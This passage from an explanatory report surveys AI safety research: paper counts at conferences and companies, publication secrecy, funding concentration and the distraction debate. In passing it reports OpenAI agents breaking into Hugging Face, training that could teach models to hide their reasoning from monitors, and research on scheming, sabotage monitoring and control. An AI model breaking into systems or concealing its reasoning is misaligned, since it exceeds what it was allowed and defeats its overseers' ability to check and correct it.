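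The 2.8% is close to the 3.2% that the 2026 study found at its three conferences over the same years. This is encouraging because the two studies used different methods. *Mind the Gap!* first searched for 216 keywords. In a test on 75 unrelated papers, 41% wrongly matched the safety keywords and 56% the ethics keywords, perhaps because the lists included everyday research words such as "testing" and "transparency". A language model then removed nearly half of the papers the search had found. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

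### New research or new labels?

Some of the growth may come from older research under a new name. An earlier brief from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" for different problems. The brief covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal instead of having its designers specify it. Researchers had been working on many of these problems for years, often without calling the work safety.

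The conference study's definition of safety focuses on frontier models, so it is much more likely to include a recent paper on getting round a chatbot's safeguards than a 2019 paper on fooling image classifiers, even if the same researcher wrote both with similar methods and motives. The study found only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, 0.7% of the total, whereas ETO's broad definition gave about 2% for a similar period. This gap is consistent with the narrower definition excluding a lot of closely related earlier work on robustness and explanation.

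One person who compiled a list of safety papers considered some by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, to be borderline. The compiler thought the papers were good, but that the work would have happened even if nobody had been worried about AI powerful enough to transform society. Whether the work would have happened anyway is a good test of whether it is new safety research, but a language model can't easily apply that test to an abstract.

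Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches can become outdated as a field's vocabulary changes. A list of safety terms from 2026 would find fewer safety papers from 2019 than from 2026, even if both years had the same number.

Relabelling can't explain all of the growth. Papers on dangerous-capability tests, scheming and model monitoring rose from almost none to 142, and these topics have no obvious older names. But they make up only 6% of the safety papers. Larger topics, such as interpretability and robustness, have long histories, so relabelling could explain much of their growth. Researchers could test this by removing words such as "safety" and "alignment" from old and new abstracts and asking experts to sort them without knowing the year.

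### What the safety papers study

The conference study gave each safety paper a single topic. These are the totals for 2019–2026.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
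| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful uses or outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could cause great harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching for bad behaviour while a model runs | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Studying models that hide their aims | 34 |
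| Control | Preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it | 9 |
| Model organisms | Deliberately creating a flawed model in order to study the flaw | 5 |

The other 111 papers cover multi-agent safety (45), agent foundations (27), policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8), biological risks (3) and the welfare of AI systems (2). Agent foundations is the theory of how goal-directed systems reason.

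Interpretability and alignment training make up nearly half of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Much of this research could help with present or future systems. Alignment training, such as RLHF, can make a chatbot easier to sell.

Six topics are mostly about AI that is more capable than today's or is working against its developers: scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms. Their 294 papers are 13% of the safety papers and about 0.5% of all papers at the three conferences. This is a low estimate of long-term safety research because it leaves out every interpretability paper, including those by people who want to detect deception in future systems. Even so, the share of papers on long-term safety can be far below the 8.3% share on safety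 as a whole.

The very small numbers are also partly due to the study's rule of assigning each paper only one topic. A method for catching a model that is trying to sabotage its task could go under control or monitoring, and the study lists nearly six times as many papers under monitoring. The researchers didn't score papers by their relevance to existential risk because they found that language models judge this poorly and people sometimes disagree. A paper's topic also doesn't show that the work made anything safer, particularly when its results come from benchmarks that mostly track capability.

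### Who is behind the papers?

Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to specialist AI safety organisations or funders. The conference study searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names from a list of these bodies, and a language model classified each match as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection.

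In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. The number of papers with a connection grew 30-fold, while the number without one rose from four to 804.

Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, but the fall doesn't depend on them. Without the 2026 papers, the totals for 2019–2025 are about 450 connected papers out of roughly 1,350, or about a third, which is twice the 2026 share of 16%. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The list may also lack some of the newest safety organisations, a more serious problem that would make the recent share look too low.

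Which organisation publishes most depends on how joint papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, the research training programme MATS comes first with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The study's rules help explain that order. It credited training programmes even when they appeared only in the acknowledgements, and it credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or supervised, but it credited a company only when its own researchers led the work. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

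In ETO's broader count, the ten companies with the most safety articles in 2019–2024 include the German engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is probably because ETO's definition of safety includes work on making AI reliable in products such as cars.

Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Acknowledgements understate Open Philanthropy's role, because a researcher may thank a training programme without mentioning who paid for it.

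### Work outside the conferences

A lot of AI safety research appears only in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts rather than as major conference papers. This may partly explain why research on control and model organisms looks so rare in the conference study. The study is therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the whole safety field.

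*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a broader search. Its author, a former trader who was new to AI safety, started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified about 3,000 of these as clearly about safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000. That is more than the conference study found but a small fraction of ETO's 56,000, even though ETO's figure stops at 2024.

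Following citations favours work related to the first 350 papers and misses new papers that few people have cited. Readers pointed out that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal, and lacked some papers from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research. It also had few blog posts, which some readers considered an important part of the field.

The author thought that most of the papers were not substantive, and that many academics write them to build a reputation rather than to reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is a newcomer's impression, based largely on a model's summaries. Even a minor paper may also help train someone who later does important work. Still, the author's impression is a reasonable warning against assuming that a hundredfold increase in papers means a hundredfold increase in progress.

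## What do AI companies publish about safety?

Frontier AI companies mostly publish safety research on training models to behave well, understanding how they work inside, and testing them before release. They publish very little about how models affect people after release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together seem to have published slightly more technical safety papers in 2025 than in 2024, although Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. This comparison leaves out system cards, the reports companies issue with new models, where some safety findings now appear instead.

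### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was on the company's website or its first author worked at the company. Each paper was given a single topic.

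| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

The top four topics account for 86% of the papers, and most of that work, including RLHF, also has commercial value. Robust models can do higher-stakes jobs, and evaluations help companies satisfy regulators. Interpretability has less direct commercial value, and Delaney and colleagues thought its popularity might reflect Anthropic's history and values. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but the corrected total is 19, so that count seems to be left over from an earlier version.

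They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas. The first is building deceptive models in order to study them, which could bring bad publicity, new regulation or legal trouble. The second is harm that AI systems from several companies cause together, where it is hard to know which company to blame. The third is safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI and could take too long to interest a business.

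The forecast about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. By mid-2026, researchers from all three companies were mentoring MATS fellows on model organisms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety. They were also mentoring fellows on control, which Delaney and colleagues had expected to grow if outside researchers showed it was promising.

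The count of 80 is probably too low. A coding error had reduced the first version to 61 papers, and IAPS's summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives that number. In a forum discussion (*IAPS*, Stein-Perlman, 2024), a Google DeepMind researcher said the dataset missed about half of his team's interpretability work. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no matching keywords in their titles and no link on the company's website. He didn't add them, because making exceptions for one company would be unfair to the others. Yet the dataset included some of Anthropic's short research updates, because Anthropic called them papers on its website.

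### Before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six leading American universities. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They kept the half or so that contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness", then used a language model to reject most of those. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

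About 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies keep much of their capability research secret, so the higher percentage doesn't show that they put a larger share of their effort into safety. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 others. If it publishes all 10 safety projects but only 40 of the others, safety makes up 20% of its papers but 10% of its projects.

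The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came largely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on subjects where models already in use could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any. After the adjustment for authorship, six company papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. None covered addiction or emotional attachment, although Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, already faced lawsuits over alleged harm to teenagers.

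The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and many of the papers it includes have little to do with safety. For example, a search for "financial" would pick up a paper on using a language model to analyse markets. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers as safety research, counting companies and universities together. But a keyword search also misses relevant papers that use different words.

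The figure for universities was only 6%, so the neglect isn't limited to companies. *Brainrot* (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with harms such as addiction and loss of skills. This may be partly because companies hold the records of how people use their models, which leaves academics with little data for studying chatbot addiction.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they say draws attention to speculative future dangers. The second criticism is nearly the opposite of the complaint that companies have given up long-term research for products. Both complaints could be partly right, because Strauss and colleagues' "alignment" category includes both work on deceptive AI and work on making a chatbot more helpful.

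Other researchers cite company papers far more often. These figures cover all generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

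On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. But a few famous papers can dominate these totals. OpenAI's best-known paper on RLHF seems to be missing from the dataset. It had about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters. Citations also measure how widely people use a method, which is a poor guide to how much safer it makes AI.

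### Are companies publishing fewer safety papers?

The *AI Safety Index* has the best count of companies' safety publications over time. The count includes technical research relevant to extreme risks, and some software and data, but excludes model cards and research focused on capabilities.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
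| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| **Total** | **22** | **34** | **38** | **20** |

If the three companies kept up the same pace for the rest of 2026, they would publish 48 papers that year. The index also lists nine papers from Meta since 2023, four from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

Small changes in this table mean little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that assesses AI companies, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute added the later papers, so the standard for inclusion may have changed. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he called his spreadsheet "currently unreliable" and said he mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers. Leaving these out matters a lot for Google DeepMind, which appears on more than twice as many conference safety papers as Anthropic when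 every affiliation is counted. He had also hoped researchers would score the papers for quality, but gave up because he expected scorers to be hard to find.

The total still shows no sign of a collapse. But output per employee fell, at least at Anthropic, which tripled in size in a year while publishing safety papers at about the same rate.

Claims that companies are publishing less are often about AI research in general rather than safety research specifically. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline at five conferences, where the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. Both figures are shares of a fast-growing total, so industry may still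 be publishing more papers than before.

Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But the number also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, even though the three conferences grew by about a third that year, so the database may have been missing recent papers.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

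In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's report drew on seven current and former scientists. Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the embargo applied to work the company considered strategic. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its Transformer paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models.

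Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. It also acknowledged a change of policy, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports. The reply doesn't really answer the scientists' complaint, because a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold those its competitors or critics would most like to read.

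Much of the reported secrecy concerned capabilities, but some of it could affect safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. People need to know about such weaknesses when deciding whether to trust a model.

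An embargo can also temporarily reduce the number of papers a company publishes, even if its research output is steady. For example, a company that finishes ten papers a year at an even pace and starts holding each one for six months will publish five in the first year of the rule and ten in every year after that. Google DeepMind's safety papers fell from 11 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, then reached 7 in the first five months of 2026. This would fit a delay, but the numbers are so small that chance could also explain them. Reorganisation may have played a part too. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors, who worked on predicting protein structures, had recently been reassigned.

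### Blogs and system cards

The apparent trend in a company's safety research can depend on where the company publishes it. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort the titles of 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But the *AI Safety Index* shows that the number of Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

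Both could be true if the number of Anthropic's other posts grew faster. But Finke's program read only Anthropic's main research page. A reader used Claude to find more than a dozen posts that appeared only on the company's separate alignment blog, including work on model organisms and lie detection. Anthropic's decline in Finke's data may be largely because the program left out that blog.

Strauss and colleagues and the *AI Safety Index* both exclude system cards, which are harder to count as research, so system cards add no papers to the table. They can still contain important findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its system cards now include research on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. It also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some released models on that reasoning during training, which could train a model to hide its actual reasoning.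 OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage.

A system card has one advantage over most papers, because it describes a model that people are about to use. But the company chooses the tests and decides how much detail to give. It also controls the timing, which matters more for a system card than for a paper, because a safety report published after the release can't help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is wise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over the delayed report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

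### Research that stays inside the company

A company can do more safety research while publishing less of it. Delaney and colleagues give reasons for not publishing results. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of a defence against jailbreaks could help attackers get round it, so Delaney and colleagues suspected that robustness research was especially likely to go unpublished. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

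Some of these are good reasons, but secrecy leaves outsiders with less to check. Suppose a company says its monitor catches 95% of attempts by a model to sabotage its work. Without the methods and test cases, nobody outside can tell whether the attempts were realistic or easy to spot. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to design evaluations that their own models will pass. Secrecy may also lead philanthropists to pay for research that a company has already finished in private, and leave other companies without a safety method that works.

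Outsiders can't easily repeat the companies' safety work. According to the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 of credit to use its models, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000. Both companies give deeper access only to selected testers.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving different people different levels of access to records of how deployed models behave. Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, since the records might otherwise be used against them in court. This access would be most useful for studying the effects of models after release, which companies and universities now neglect. It would be much less useful for checking a company's unpublished experiments on unreleased models.

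## How much do a few well-funded organisations shape the field?

A few organisations strongly influence AI safety research outside universities. Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half of the money in Manifund's table, largely decides which independent groups can grow quickly. Anthropic employs many safety researchers and affects what others study. Both have less control over academic work, where most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from people with no visible connection to specialist safety organisations or funders.

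### What the largest grants buy

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | A new organisation for alignment research |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Two years | Expanding its technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Benchmarks, data and the economics of AI |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Not stated | Research, fellowships and events |

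Coefficient Giving funded the first three awards, all from 2026. They total about $300 million, roughly 30% of what it expected to commit to AI safety that year.

The award to Resolution, worth up to $160 million, is larger than the $157 million that Coefficient gave to all technical safety research in 2025. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, wants to use AI to speed up mathematical theory and careful experiments on alignment. It will receive a base of $108 million, and another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power. The hiring condition makes sense because experienced staff are harder to find than money in this field. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so Resolution will also become a minor funder.

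Redwood Research, which studies AI control, had already received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The newer grant seems to be separate, since only the November one appears in the public records. Together they would total more than $106 million in under a year. In 2023, Redwood received $5.3 million from Coefficient.

Some of that money paid for people who could respond to an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has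 an interest in saying so, but government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and few other people could have investigated at short notice.

Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, which raises its yearly support from at most $8.5 million to almost $23 million. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. It mostly measures AI progress rather than making models safer, but safety researchers and funders rely on its data.

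FAR.AI has the broadest support of the four. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Georgetown centre CSET and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, train at least 20 fellows annually and start a technical governance team. It argues that having several funders protects its independence. That is probably right, but FAR.AI doesn't publish each funder's share, and the five may not all be independent sources of money, because Coefficient gave $55 million to found CSET in 2019.

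### Computing and salaries

Safety research has become expensive partly because researchers now run many experiments on capable models. Suppose a team compares 20 ways of monitoring an AI agent, testing each one five times on each of 500 tasks. At $2 a run, the 50,000 runs cost $100,000, and the team may have to repeat them when a new model comes out. Resolution also plans to pay for AI models to work on proofs and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. It has ruled out large training runs, which would cost far more.

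The other big cost is pay. Resolution says its salaries are well above those at nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that frontier AI companies offer.

University groups work with much less money. Schmidt Sciences' 2025 programme, which mostly supports academics, spent about $10 million on 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. Resolution's base grant could pay for about 290 projects of that size. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median salary for technical staff, so one such salary would cover about five students' stipends, before tuition and overheads. The comparison slightly understates the cost of university research, because universities often pay for the professor and the building from other budgets.

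Whether a funder should prefer one Resolution or 290 academic projects depends on what is limiting the research. The 290 small grants may all fall short if progress requires a large team with plenty of computing, but they have a better chance of finding the right approach if nobody knows which one will work. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science isn't set up to support work at the scale of the most advanced models. He runs a nonprofit that competes with universities for grants, but academics say similar things. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models. According to Transformer, though, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

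### Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest organisation to classify. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. It is now one of the largest employers of safety researchers, but its products also bring in billions of dollars, and it advertises far more sales jobs than alignment jobs.

Its legal documents commit it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made very similar promises, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute on how companies can be held to their missions.

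Anthropic's defenders argue that a company has to be among the leaders in AI to influence the others. Such a company, they say, can pay researchers to study the most capable models before release, and can show rivals and governments that a safety measure is practical. Critics answer that a third strong competitor makes everyone move faster, because OpenAI and Google have to respond when Anthropic's models attract customers and investors, and all three then have less time to make each model safe.

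A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose dangerously capable AI would arrive in *T* months without Anthropic. Anthropic brings the date forward by *m* months, but raises the amount of safety work done each month by a fraction *f*. The total amount of safety work completed in time increases only if:

(1 + *f*)(*T* − *m*) > *T*

If a 36-month timeline shrinks by 6 months, monthly safety work has to rise by more than 20% for the total to increase. McAleese's 2025 count put 40 of the field's roughly 600 technical researchers at Anthropic. Those 40 add about 7% to the other 560, enough to make up for the timeline shrinking by 2.4 months.

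This is only an illustration, because nobody knows *m*, and an hour of safety work on a very capable model may be worth much more than an hour today. The 7% is also too high in one respect, because many of those 40 people would have worked on safety elsewhere. But McAleese probably undercounted Anthropic's team, and the figure leaves out any influence on other companies. If Anthropic led its rivals to do much more safety work, that could easily matter more than its own staff's work.

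The evidence on how much a few well-funded organisations shape the field is mixed. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks over the next eight months, and 16 companies promised to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why other companies adopted them.

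Rivals did not follow Anthropic's example in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to stop the US military from using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and rivals accepted the terms it had refused, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. Anthropic was willing to give up business on principle, and its competitors took that business. Rivals seem more likely to follow its example when doing so costs them little.

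### Narrow research agendas

Critics of concentrated funding worry that a small group of like-minded people decides which questions matter. Lazar and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the main technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They wanted "sociotechnical" research, which also examines the people and institutions around a system. For example, a model that follows every instruction could still do great harm if an employer used it to watch workers all day, and better alignment wouldn't prevent that.

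Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions to describe how the AI safety community sustains itself. A student might join a reading group, learn which problems the community considers important, use its career advice to get a job at an AI company, and then write papers for the same forums. As members move into companies, universities and government, they take their assumptions with them. The paper explains well how ideas spread, but such a study can't show how much research would differ without the community.

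Transformer's later article reports more specific complaints. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal processes in detail, "misguided". He attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream academic work. Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming with ape-language experiments 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour.

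The field has opened up a lot since Ahmed and colleagues described it. Most safety papers at the leading conferences now come from people outside the specialist safety organisations, and so do most of the reviewers. But the largest grants still go mainly to technical work by established members of the community. Lazar and Nelson's criticism applies quite well to the grants for Resolution and Redwood, and less well to FAR.AI's governance team or Epoch AI's work on economics.

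### Does money lead research?

If funders create research fashions, grants for a topic should usually come before papers on it. A history of AI safety published in 2026 tried to compare the two. It sorted 323 sourced events, dated from 2005 to June 2026, into 18 research directions, then counted the papers on each direction by searching titles and abstracts for particular phrases.

To compare topics, the history divides the number of papers on a topic by the number its grants would predict:

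papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar × grants for the topic)

Interpretability received only $1.04 million in grants but had about 37 times as many papers per dollar as the field average. Governance received more money than its number of papers would predict. The author concluded that money and research attention rarely match and that one often follows the other by years.

The collection is useful as a timeline, but its funding figures are incomplete, so the claim that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023 is doubtful. It includes only 79 grants, worth $764 million, while Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025 alone. The grants recorded from 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed in 2025. Some of the government entries are also budgets for several years, or for testing and staff.

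Interpretability's high score depends heavily on what counts as funding. The data leaves out spending by Anthropic and other companies, which pay for a lot of this research. The author also counted grants separately from investments, so the score excludes the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Adding that investment would reduce the score from 37 to about 0.8, moving interpretability from extremely underfunded to slightly overfunded.

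The score doesn't measure timing either. The yearly figures count general support for Redwood as AI control funding starting in 2021, so the money seems to arrive well before most of the papers. Redwood didn't set out its control research agenda until about 2023, so the early grants probably paid for other projects. For evaluations, the work came before the recorded funding. One of the first groups to test models for dangerous abilities started in 2022, but the history has no grants for evaluations before 2024.

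These examples suggest that funders sometimes pay a team that goes on to invent a topic, and sometimes fund a topic that is already popular. A better test, which nobody seems to have done yet, would use complete yearly data on grants and papers for each topic. If a topic's grants predicted its papers two years later better than its papers predicted later grants, that would be good evidence that funders lead the field.

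### Dependence on one donor

Funders can decide which organisations survive, even if they don't choose the research topics. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to find others once it has results. If Coefficient changed its priorities, Resolution might have to cut staff or close, however good its research was.

Long grants reduce this risk. Epoch AI, for example, can plan for three years without worrying about its largest donor's next decision. But researchers may still avoid criticising a funder they will need again. It is hard to know how common this is, because self-censorship rarely leaves a public record. Transformer's article is a small piece of evidence against it, because it criticises the circle of donors and researchers around Coefficient, the publication's main funder. A researcher with no other source of income might be more cautious.

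Having more funders helps only if they make decisions separately. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* praises the global health grant but points out that it tied two of effective altruism's biggest funders more closely together. The same can happen in AI safety when Coefficient supports a smaller grantmaker.

### Political influence

The most serious political accusation comes from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*. Wang alleges that effective altruists used political committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI.

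Shared donors and similar messages show that a network exists, but they don't prove a secret plan. Some of the network's aims are public. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Groups that agree on a policy often coordinate, including companies that oppose regulation.

Hidden influence is still a reasonable concern. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is spending that amount on journalism about AI. Coefficient supports policy work as well as research, and recently hired a new head of AI policy in Washington. A politician could hear the same argument from a think tank, a researcher and a reporter without realising that one donor supported all three. Clear disclosure of funding in each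 report and article would help a lot and cost almost nothing.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answered that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether the discussion takes attention from bias, misinformation or job losses.

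Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups. Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely it was, and how large the impact would be.

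The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not given | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not given | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not given | +0.36 | +0.07 |
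| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not given | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for chance findings. After the adjustment, the only statistically significant results were the two increases for existential harm and Study 1's increase for immediate harm. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm was the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every group in Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

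This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a survey participant can worry about two problems at once, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million on both. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, so they can't show how years of coverage might affect editors or officials.

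Other research suggests that campaigners who want public support have little reason to focus on extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They found messages about jobs, relationships and mental health more promising.

Researchers would have to track budgets to find out whether money has moved away from present harms. Lazar and Nelson pointed out in 2023 that major companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with existing systems. That fits the distraction argument, but companies cut costs for many reasons, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In May 2026, Anthropic was advertising more jobs in trust and safety than in safety and alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* recommends judging each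 project on its merits, whichever kind of harm it addresses. Funders who did that would still have to choose between projects.

### Conflicts of interest

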